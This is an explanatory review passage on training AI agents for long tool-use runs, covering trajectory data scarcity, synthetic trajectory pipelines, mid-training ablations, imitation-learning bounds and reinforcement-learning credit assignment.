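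A model can learn from the published fix what a correct answer looks like, but it can't learn to ask the customer a question or abandon the theory about the calendar software.

The simplest reason is that people publish results without the steps that produced them. Someone who wants a working shop doesn't need a record of the two days spent building it. The steps are also missing when an agent does the work. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) notes that a pull request (a proposed change to a software project) doesn't show which files the agent read, which commands it ran or how it responded when tests failed.

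People also remove their dead ends. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions of developers working with coding agents. Only 59% of the code the agents wrote ended up in the versions the developers saved. The developers discarded most of the rest, so anyone with only the saved versions would not see it.

Companies that prepare training data often remove more tool-use runs. REDSearcher's developers kept only runs that reached a correct answer without many failed actions. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a training recipe connected with NVIDIA's Nemotron models, filters out unfinished runs, malformed calls and repetitive inspection of files. This filtering keeps a model from copying bad habits, but it can also remove examples of an agent recovering from errors.

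Even when a record exists, it often covers only half of the interaction. A command history lists what the developer typed but not what the computer printed. A server log lists the requests that reached the server but not what the developer saw on the screen. Clicks are often not recorded. To reconstruct the full interaction, someone would have to match these records, and most people have no reason to keep them.

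Companies rarely publish complete records because the records may contain customers' details, passwords or information about unreleased products. According to Richards and colleagues, Microsoft researchers analyzed 13.5 million conversations with coding agents but published only overall statistics. TraceLab, another collection, contains 4,265 conversations from 43 developers, but the prompts, the tool inputs and everything the agents wrote were removed before release.

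A company with its own users can still train on usage data that it doesn't release. IQuest Research builds some of its training tasks from patterns in usage logs, after removing details that could identify people. The search company Perplexity contributed a small part of the agent data in the Nemotron recipe. Outside researchers have no such data, so they may report greater scarcity than the largest AI companies face.

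The published fix also omits waiting times. It records only the date the developer saved it, not the overnight wait for the customer's reply or the 40 minutes the tests took. Such text therefore contains few examples of someone starting a slow job, doing something else and returning when the result is ready, which is the skill needed to handle AsyncTool's delayed results.

More complete records of human work would still contain few examples of anyone noticing and correcting the mistakes that models make, because people make different ones. A human developer is unlikely to invent a stock symbol while waiting for the real one, or to pass the placeholder `YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY` to a tool, as agents in earlier examples did. To find examples of such corrections, developers need records of models at work, preferably including the model they are training.

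### Why single calls are easier to learn from the web

Text that resembles single tool calls, by contrast, is common on the web. The call `get_weather("Paris")` could be a line in an ordinary program. Documentation for a weather service typically lists its functions and parameters, and often gives an example request with the response.

For *MidTool*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected about 10.8 million documents that could help a model learn to use tools, including manuals, troubleshooting pages and public code. They note that most knowledge about using tools never appears as a clean demonstration by an agent. They added artificial exercises to many documents but left 69% of code files unchanged, compared with 36% of web pages and 31% of PDFs. They say this is because code already contains much of what a model needs to learn about calling tools.

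Code contains chains of calls as well. A program may fetch an invoice, read the order number from it and use that number to fetch the order. But the programmer plans and writes the whole chain before any call returns a result, so the program doesn't show anyone reading an unexpected result and changing course. Training on such programs may also be why models could use AsyncFC's placeholders without special training, since a placeholder works much like a variable in a program.

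Even artificial data made to teach tool use can consist mainly of short runs. In MidTool's trajectories, the median number of tool calls is between two and four, depending on the source, though the longest trajectory has 103.

### What the web does preserve

The web does contain some records of how people work. A project's commit history stores the saved changes in order, including some that developers later reversed. Discussions of software faults can run for weeks and include wrong guesses, requests for information and dated replies. If the shop's customer had reported the wrong delivery date in a public discussion, the thread would still show the question about the time of her order and the overnight wait. People also paste commands and their output into forums when they need help, and tutorials often describe the result to expect after each step.

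*Hephaestus* (2025) describes using high-quality agent data to find similar documents in web crawls, with a focus on API documentation and records of actions. Meituan calls trajectories extremely scarce but says procedural knowledge is abundant in tutorials and instructions. Both can be true because text often contains fragments of the process but rarely a complete record connecting the goal, actions, replies and corrections.

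Since 2025, agents have left more complete records. GitHub, the largest host of public code, runs coding agents on its own computers and displays their logs for public projects. Richards and colleagues collected 635,886 sessions from May 2025 to September 2026. The logs contain 28.5 million tool calls with their arguments and results, as well as the developers' requests and the agents' reasoning. They include sessions that ended in an error and sessions whose changes the project never accepted.

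SWE-chat contains about 2 million tool calls from sessions that developers chose to publish. Users corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent, or reported a failure, in about half of their turns. Records like these preserve some of the failures and corrections that a published fix leaves out, though Richards and colleagues warn that the way SWE-chat was collected favors successful sessions.

### Is the scarcity easing?

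Training data for programming agents has clearly become less scarce. In late 2025, *Let It Flow* (2025) reported that open sources didn't provide enough good trajectories to train capable programming agents. By October 2026, the Nemotron recipe included over one million trajectories with 30 million tool calls, only slightly more calls than AgentLogs contains. Developers have produced much of the new material by running agents on artificial tasks.

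There is still much less trajectory data than ordinary text. The trajectories in the Nemotron recipe total about 39 billion tokens, while Kimi K2's pre-training used 15.5 trillion, roughly 400 times as many.

The public logs also lack variety. GitHub's Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the recorded runs in AgentLogs, and all the work is software development. An agent that settles invoices can't learn from these logs how suppliers answer emails. The supply may not keep growing either. New sessions fell from about 3,000 a day in early April 2026 to about 840 a day by September.

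Most of the recorded runs are fairly short. AgentLogs sessions average 46 tool calls, and SWE-chat's totals work out to about nine calls per user message. Agents on OSWorld 2.0 made several times as many calls per task. Public data is therefore becoming plentiful for programming runs of a few dozen calls, but not for office work that takes hundreds of calls and days of waiting.

### How well a model predicts a trajectory

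Another way to study the gap is to measure how well a model predicts trajectories that it hasn't seen. IQuest Research does this with a measure called bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j} \log_2 p(t_j \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{j-1})$$

Here $t_j$ is a token in the scored part of the trajectory, $p$ is the probability the model assigns it given everything before it, and $B$ is the length of that part in bytes. If a model assigns a 100-byte command a probability of 1 in 1,024, the loss is 10 bits, or 0.1 bits per byte. A lower score means a better prediction. Dividing by bytes allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently.

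IQuest Research uses the measure to follow a model's progress during training, but it published no scores. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) published scores in *Before They Can Solve*. They replayed successful programming runs by strong agents and ran the tests after every change to the code. They treated the first step after which the tests passed as the decisive step, and measured how well ten base models predicted the action at that step.

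The base models that predicted these actions best usually became the best programming agents. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between how well they predicted the actions and how well they did on SWE-bench Verified after tuning was 0.96, although the runs came from a different benchmark. For HumanEval, a standard test of writing short programs, the correlation was −0.39.

Each company had tuned its models differently, which could have affected the result, so Yu and colleagues gave three of the base models identical tuning. The third column of the table shows how often a base model solved a task at least once in 32 attempts when it started from the decisive step, with the strong agent's earlier work in its context.

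| Base model | Bits per byte | Solved from the decisive step | SWE-bench Verified after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.149 | 13.1% | 28.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.100 | 34.6% | 53.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 0.092 | 46.9% | 61.2% |

Small differences in bits per byte add up over a whole action. For a 500-byte action, the gap between the first and last models means Qwen gives it a probability about 380 million times as high as the other model does.

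These scores rank models, but they don't show how rare trajectories are on the web. Some developers may have added trajectories to a base model's training before releasing it. To find out how unfamiliar trajectories are, researchers would also have to compare these scores with the same models' scores on ordinary code.

One result from Yu and colleagues does support the developers' claims. Bits per byte predicted later success better when they left out the formatting around each tool call, especially for a set of runs in which the decisive step often came early. They suspect that base models predict the format poorly until the context contains several examples of it. If so, tool calls in this form are unfamiliar to a base model, but it can learn the format quickly.

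The measure also avoids a weakness of multiple-choice tests. Yu and colleagues audited 1,682 of the questions that Qin and colleagues had made from records of software work, and found that 43% didn't support the official answer as the only correct one. This makes the strong correlation that Qin and colleagues reported harder to interpret.

The third column of the table suggests that base models already have part of the ability. Yu and colleagues report that base models almost never complete such a task from the beginning, because they can't operate the harness, but sometimes produce the step that solves it when given a good history. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) describes an adapted harness in which base models can attempt whole tasks by continuing the text. Part of the difficulty is therefore the unfamiliar format.

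But in Yu and colleagues' test, a much stronger agent had completed every step before the decisive one. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* objects to measures of this kind because they score fixed examples instead of the model's own behavior. A base model may predict a strong agent's next command well but still be unable to recover from its own mistakes.

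## How is the ability trained, and does practice on single calls carry over?

Natural text contains few long sequences of tool calls, so developers generate their own. They may train a model on billions of tokens of these synthetic trajectories in mid-training, fine-tune it on a smaller, more carefully checked set, and then use reinforcement learning to train it on its own attempts.

### Making a trajectory

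Moonshot AI describes one production line for trajectories in *Kimi K2*:

1. **Tools.** The company collected descriptions of more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub. A language model invented over 20,000 more, starting from broad fields such as financial trading and robot control.
2. **Agents.** Software combined different instructions with different selections of tools to create thousands of agents.
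3. **Tasks.** For each agent, a model wrote tasks ranging from simple to complex. Each task came with a rubric, which lists what counts as success, how the agent should use its tools and what to check along the way.
4. **Attempts.** One model played the user, with a personality and a way of speaking. A simulator played the tools. It kept track of what each call had changed, and it returned some partial failures and unusual results on purpose.
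5. **Filtering.** Another model compared each attempt with the rubric, and only the successful attempts went into the training data.

Moonshot used a software simulator and a judge to produce tens of thousands of examples for fine-tuning. The simulator is the weak point, because it can make up an order total that looks plausible to the judge even if real software would never return it. For programming tasks, Moonshot therefore ran real code and checked the results with real tests.

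Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes a way to avoid simulated results. The company builds small working programs and maps which tools need output from which others. Its software picks a chain of tools from this map and writes a task that the chain would solve. For the invoice task, it might pick "search invoices", "fetch order" and "change invoice", then write the user's request. Running the chain and inspecting the database shows whether the solution works.

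Meituan also makes short trajectories longer by leaving a tool call's argument out of the request. For example, if the request no longer gives the order number, the agent has to make another call to find it. Repeating this step turns a single call into a sequence of calls.

### Turning web pages into decisions

Fine-tuning on such trajectories is hard for a model that has rarely seen one. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* that the model has to learn how agents behave and copy an expert's choices at the same time. They therefore added a mid-training stage, in which the model trains on about 200 billion tokens of agent data and related text, then on another 100 billion with longer contexts.

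Much of this material starts as ordinary text. One example uses three facts connected with Paris: the number of visitors to the Louvre, a bedbug outbreak, and aircraft orders at the 2025 air show. Without naming Paris, a model turns them into a question about which buyer ordered as many aircraft as it took options on. The answer is Riyadh Air. A model then writes a plan and the first tool call, but nobody executes the call, which keeps the data cheap because web searches cost money.

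About half of these first steps were good. A judge model that knew the underlying facts rejected 43.5% of them, and 82% of those it kept were good. Other examples covered the end of a run, where a model has all the facts and must work out the answer.

The second kind of material reuses recorded runs, including failed ones that developers would normally discard. At each step, a model writes several alternatives to the action the agent took. The training text lists all the options in random order, followed by the agent's choice and its real result, and ends with whether the run succeeded. The aim is to teach the model to choose among actions instead of following a fixed sequence.

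Su and colleagues tested 50 billion tokens of each mixture on a 30-billion-parameter model. All three versions in the table then had the same fine-tuning on whole trajectories. BrowseComp tests the ability to find obscure facts on the web.

| Mid-training | BrowseComp, English | BrowseComp, Chinese | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 29.8% | 67.0% |
| Plans, first calls and final reasoning | 31.4% | 37.0% | 72.8% |
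| The same, plus recorded runs | 31.4% | 40.1% | 69.9% |

The gain on GAIA is six of 103 questions, so it could be chance, but the gain on Chinese BrowseComp is less likely to be. More data had diminishing returns. Average pass@3 rose by 8 points as the data grew to 315 billion tokens, and 3.8 of those points came from the first 15 billion.

However, the comparison model had no extra training. A fairer comparison would use a model trained on another 50 billion tokens of ordinary web text, because some of the improvement may come from training on more text.

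### Rebuilding how a program was written

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, included a control of this kind. They took about 300,000 finished code repositories and had a model simulate how a team of agents might have written each one. A main agent plans the project and assigns each file to a sub-agent, which reads the files it needs, thinks, and writes its own file.

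An invented history can easily drift from the real program, so the researchers inserted the real file contents wherever a sub-agent reads a file and the real code wherever it writes one. In one version, they also improved the invented reasoning. A model proposed two rewrites of each thought, and a rewrite replaced the original if it made the real code easier to predict.

The training leaves tool results out of the loss, which is the error that training tries to reduce:

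$$L = -\sum_j m_j \log p(t_j \mid t_1, \ldots, t_{j-1})$$

Here $t_j$ is a token of the trajectory, and $m_j$ is 1 if the agent wrote the token and 0 if it came from a tool. The model still reads tool results, such as Marlow's reply, and uses them to predict its next action, but it isn't trained to predict the results themselves.

The researchers trained three versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20 billion tokens each. Only 12% of the training text differed between versions: it was plain code from the repositories, the first reconstructed trajectories or the improved ones. On Qin and colleagues' questions about individual steps of agents' work, the model trained with plain code scored 29.0%, the one with the first reconstructions 30.1% and the one with the improved reconstructions 29.7%. On short programming problems, the models scored 34.8%, 36.6% and 37.2%, in the same order.

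These gains are small, and nobody tested the models on whole runs. The reconstructions also omit much of what makes long runs difficult. Their agents can only read and write files, and every file they write is the finished version, so the reconstructions contain no failed tests and no wrong theories that an agent later abandons. For the delivery-date bug described earlier, a reconstruction would explain the corrected line but leave out the mistaken suspicion about the calendar software.

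### Mixing skills with trajectories

Jiang and colleagues combined exercises in single skills with whole trajectories. Their 20.3-billion-token mixture contains filtered documents and code, exercises made from those documents, and trajectories built around real tools. The exercises include choosing a tool, finding an argument in a manual and recognizing the order of a procedure, along with some short runs.

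With the same fine-tuning, mid-training raised pass@1 on τ²-Bench from 8.5% to 12.2% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and from 10.4% to 14.8% for one with 8 billion. Mid-training still helped after reinforcement learning, in which the models practised on their own attempts. It raised the score from 13.0% to 20.0% for the 4-billion model and from 17.6% to 21.3% for the 8-billion model.

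Mid-training did not improve scores on web research. Both models scored zero on the web research part of MCP-Universe, a test that uses live services, with and without mid-training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that long searches need their own training trajectories.

Meituan used far more data, devoting 540 billion tokens to long-context mid-training, some of them from synthetic trajectories. The model trained this way had a higher pass@k on τ²-Bench than one trained with the company's older recipe. The finished model scored 88.2% on the benchmark, but that score also reflects extensive reinforcement learning.

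### Why good demonstrations may not be enough

A model that copies successful runs practises only in the situations those runs reached. If it makes a mistake, it may end up in a situation that no demonstration covers.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how costly this can be in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Suppose that a run has $T$ steps, a bad step costs at most 1, and the imitator makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step of an expert's run. The chance that it leaves the expert's path at some point is at most $\varepsilon T$. In the worst case, it is then lost and every later step goes wrong as well, which costs up to $T$. The extra cost compared with the expert is therefore at most

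$$\varepsilon T \times T = \varepsilon T^2$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the imitator has about a 10% chance of leaving the path and can lose up to 100 steps when it does, so the bound is 10 steps.

Now suppose the model also trains in the situations it reaches by itself, with an expert supplying the right action each time. DAgger, a method Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, is based on this idea. If the model still errs once in a thousand steps and can recover immediately, the extra cost is at most $\varepsilon T$, or 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure.

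More generally, the second bound is $u \varepsilon T$, where $u$ is the most harm one mistake can do even if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. $u$ is small for a mistyped command but large for a duplicate order that nobody can cancel, where practice at recovering doesn't help much.

Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra challenged the pessimistic reading of this analysis in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). The $T^2$ comes from treating the error rate per step, $\varepsilon$, as fixed. But a developer starts with a number of demonstrations, and longer demonstrations contain more decisions to learn from. If one model makes all the decisions, its error rate per step can therefore fall as the demonstrations get longer.

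For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they showed that the extra cost is at most about

$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of different behaviours the model could learn, and $R$ is the maximum total reward for a run. If each step earns up to 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows in proportion to length, as it does with DAgger. If only the final pass or fail counts, then $R = 1$ and the bound does not depend on length. The result applies to standard training that maximises the probability of the expert's actions, which is how developers fine-tune language models. Foster, Block and Misra also showed that asking the expert for help during practice can't improve on this bound without further assumptions.

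So length alone doesn't make imitation fail. But the result assumes that the model can learn the expert's behaviour, which is doubtful when a small model copies a much larger one. If the small model can't, it will keep making some mistakes however many demonstrations it sees, and it will need to know how to recover from them. Demonstrations selected for being free of errors teach it little about recovery.

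### One score for a hundred calls

In reinforcement learning, the model practises in situations that its own actions create, including those that follow from its mistakes. It is hard to tell which actions led to success or failure.

The search agent in *REDSearcher* made about 100 tool calls per question when its reinforcement learning began. The only reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its developers used a common method called GRPO, which makes several attempts at each question and compares each reward $r_k$ with the average for the group:

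$$A_k = \frac{r_k - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so $A_k$ is about 1.7 for a success and −0.6 for a failure. Training makes every action in an attempt more or less likely according to $A_k$. It can therefore make 20 useless searches more likely because they were part of a successful run, or 99 sensible calls less likely because they were in a failed run with one bad call.

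Over many attempts, these errors partly cancel out, because useful actions occur more often in successful runs. REDSearcher's average score on four tests rose from 47.4 to 51.3, while its average number of calls fell from 100.6 to 90.1. A model can therefore learn something from a single pass or fail for each whole run, including which calls to leave out.

But the model learns nothing from a question if its attempts all fail or all succeed, because every $A_k$ is then zero. REDSearcher therefore removed questions that were too easy or too hard. This is also why developers train on demonstrations first, because a model that never completes a long run has no successful attempts to reinforce.

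Each attempt is also slow and expensive. REDSearcher built a local copy of part of the web, with tens of millions of documents, so that early experiments wouldn't depend on live searches.

### Estimating the value of a call

Scoring each step would give the model more to learn from, but someone has to supply the scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, train a second model to estimate them. It predicts the chance that the run will succeed if the agent makes call $a$ in situation $s_t$:

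$$V(s_t, a) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid s_t, a)$$

Suppose the invoice agent has found the €380 difference and could either email Marlow or change the invoice straight away. Both calls are easy to write, but the first might have a value of 0.8 and the second 0.2. A model can't learn this comparison from a record of the run, which shows only the call the agent made. The researchers therefore collected pairs of alternatives from three sources.

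- **Recorded runs.** Different runs sometimes reach similar situations and then use different tools. The researchers compared how often each choice led to success.
- **A simple simulator.** It executes no tools. It gives each tool a chance of working and each move from one tool to the next a chance of being reliable, and then multiplies them. A path with three tools at 0.9 and two moves at 0.95 has a value of about 0.66.
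- **A language model's judgment.** The model imagines how a run would continue after each of two choices and judges whether it would succeed.

During training and later use, the agent proposes several calls, and the second model picks the one with the best combination of estimated value and confidence. The estimates also contribute to the reward. With $c_t$ as the confidence at step $t$, this part of the reward is roughly the weighted average

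$$r = \frac{\sum_t c_t V(s_t, a_t)}{\sum_t c_t}$$

If the estimates are good, a failed run that stayed promising until step 80 scores higher than one that was lost at step 20. The agent can then learn from a group of attempts even if they all fail. However, the reward is one number for the whole run, so it doesn't show which call was bad. The estimates distinguish between individual calls only when the second model chooses among them.

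On three benchmarks with two small models, the method raised the success rate by an average of 9.9 percentage points over the best earlier method. Average success fell from 49.7% to 44.4% without the new part of the reward, to 43.7% without the second model's help in choosing calls during practice, and to 38.6% without the simulator's examples. The size of the last drop is surprising, since the simulator uses the same crude multiplication that the programming chains only partly followed.

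The results show less about long runs than the paper's title suggests. The benchmarks average about 13.5, 6.4 and 3.2 calls per task, and the largest gain was on the benchmark with the shortest tasks. GPT-4o read the transcript of each run and judged whether it had succeeded. That helps explain how a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 could score 47.8% on Toolathlon tasks, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 38.6% under the benchmark's own check of the final state. The comparison between methods may still be fair, because the same judge scored them all.

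### What happens after practice on single calls

The cleanest test of carry-over would be to train one copy of a model on single calls and another on long runs, then compare them on long runs. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) comes close to this test, but with short conversations instead of long runs. Training a small Qwen model on single-turn examples slightly improved its single-turn score on the Berkeley leaderboard, but the gain didn't carry over to its multi-turn score, which stayed roughly the same.

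Training on multi-turn examples didn't raise the multi-turn score in that experiment either. The paper suggests that the quality of the trajectories and how closely they match the test may matter more than their number. If so, single-turn practice may have failed for reasons that aren't specific to single calls. The leaderboard's scoring also penalizes some sensible questions, which makes the results harder to interpret.

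*UI-Copilot* (2026) reports that AgentCPM-GUI-8B does very well on single-step tests but completes only 16.4% of tasks on AndroidWorld, which require a series of actions on a phone. The model was trained by reinforcement learning on single steps of operating a screen. That training was not enough for the longer tasks, but without the model's score beforehand, we can't tell whether it helped.

*Trajectory2Gym* (2026) compares two 8-billion-parameter models that score 77.6% and 78.6% on the Berkeley leaderboard and tie on its basic multi-turn part. On τ²-Bench, they are 47.5 points apart. The paper concludes that skill at function calling does not transfer to tasks where later actions must stay consistent with what happened earlier. But the models were trained differently, and τ²-Bench also tests how an agent talks to customers and follows a shop's rules. The gap is therefore strong evidence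 that a good leaderboard score doesn't guarantee success on longer tasks, but weaker evidence about the cause.

### When one score rises and the other falls

MidTool's ablations remove parts of the training mixture but keep the model and the fine-tuning the same, which makes them more informative. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The first column shows results on the leaderboard's "live" section of single-turn requests from real users.

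| Mid-training | Single-turn requests | Multi-turn conversations | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| A general mixture of similar size | 51.7% | 16.1% | 7.4% |
| Documents and code only | 52.6% | 13.9% | 7.3% |
| Documents and code, plus trajectories from real tools | 55.8% | 18.8% | 4.2% |
| Documents and code, plus exercises made from them | 50.3% | 21.0% | 9.0% |
| The full mixture | 57.7% | 26.6% | 12.2% |

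Every kind of mid-training improved single-turn calls by at least 6 points, but only the full mixture clearly improved τ²-Bench. Documents and code alone produced most of the single-turn gain. Adding the trajectories from real tools raised the single-turn score by another 3 points but lowered the τ²-Bench score from 7.3% to 4.2%. Most of these trajectories are short, so they may have taught the model to write good calls without teaching it to continue through a long task.

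Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on models without mid-training. They trained in simulated environments for up to 20 turns at a time. The larger model's τ²-Bench score rose from 10.4% to 17.6%, while its score on single-turn requests fell from 51.2% to 39.6%. The smaller model's scores moved in the same directions, but its single-turn score fell by only 4 points.

If a long run were only a series of single calls, these scores should usually rise and fall together. But adding the trajectories improved single calls and lowered the τ²-Bench score, and reinforcement learning did the reverse. This evidence is limited because these small models fail most τ²-Bench tasks, so a difference of a point or two means little. Also, none of the mixtures consisted of single calls alone. Improving one ability doesn't have to weaken the other, since reinforcement learning hardly changed the single-turn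 scores of models trained on the full mixture.

### The evidence that small skills do carry over

Other experiments give more support to practising small pieces of the task. In REDSearcher's mid-training, the model first learned two skills without using tools: finding relevant facts in noisy documents and breaking a vague goal into parts. It then trained on conversations with tools and long searches. The developers fine-tuned a copy of the model after each stage.

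| Last stage completed | BrowseComp, English | BrowseComp, Chinese | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mid-training | 34.7% | 26.8% | 42.8% |
| Finding facts | 36.6% | 27.3% | 43.2% |
| Planning | 37.0% | 29.8% | 44.8% |
| Tool use and long searches | 40.4% | 38.8% | 47.4% |

Training on separate skills raised the average score by about 2 points, and training on trajectories then added nearly 3. On Chinese BrowseComp, the skills training added 3 points and the trajectory training added 9. Some of the gain from trajectories may come from longer contexts, which grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens at the same time.

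Su and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. Training on plans and first calls that included no tool results, together with the examples of final reasoning, improved performance on searches that allow up to 128 calls. Better reasoning at the first step was also associated with a higher chance of completing the task, which would make sense if many runs fail because they start with a wrong plan.

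In both cases, though, the model then learned to copy whole trajectories before the test. The results show that practice on small pieces makes later training on full runs more effective, but not that it can replace that training. The pieces also taught planning and reading rather than ordinary function calls. Agents need these skills in long runs, but a simple call such as a weather lookup hardly uses them. Similarly, when Song and colleagues predicted agent scores from short questions, planning problems were much more useful than function calls.

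### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains a model on single calls alone and then tests it on runs of increasing length. Designing such a study requires deciding what separates the two kinds of training. When a model copies a trajectory, the loss is a sum over its steps:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

Each term concerns one action, so copying a run of 100 steps is the same as copying 100 single actions, provided that each comes with its full history $h_t$. A single-call exercise lacks that history.

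Researchers could therefore train two copies of a model on the same set of trajectories, giving one the whole runs and the other the same calls as separate requests with every argument supplied. For example, "Fetch order 5520" would replace the step in which the agent had to find the order number in an earlier result. They would train a third copy on the same amount of ordinary text. The base model's training data should be public, so that the researchers could check that it didn't already include thousands of trajectories.

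All three copies would then attempt the same kind of task at several lengths, as in SkillHorizon, with no further training on trajectories. Some tasks should include late results and failed calls. The researchers would also measure how accurately each copy writes single calls, and compare the first two copies at points in training where that accuracy is equal. If those two did equally well at every length, the histories would have added nothing. If the copy trained on whole runs did increasingly better than the other as tasks got longer, long runs would need practice that single calls don't provide.

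A second version would use reinforcement learning, with one copy of the model rewarded for each correct call and another only for finishing the task. The models would have to be strong enough to complete some of the longest tasks, because if both scored zero, the results wouldn't show a difference between them.
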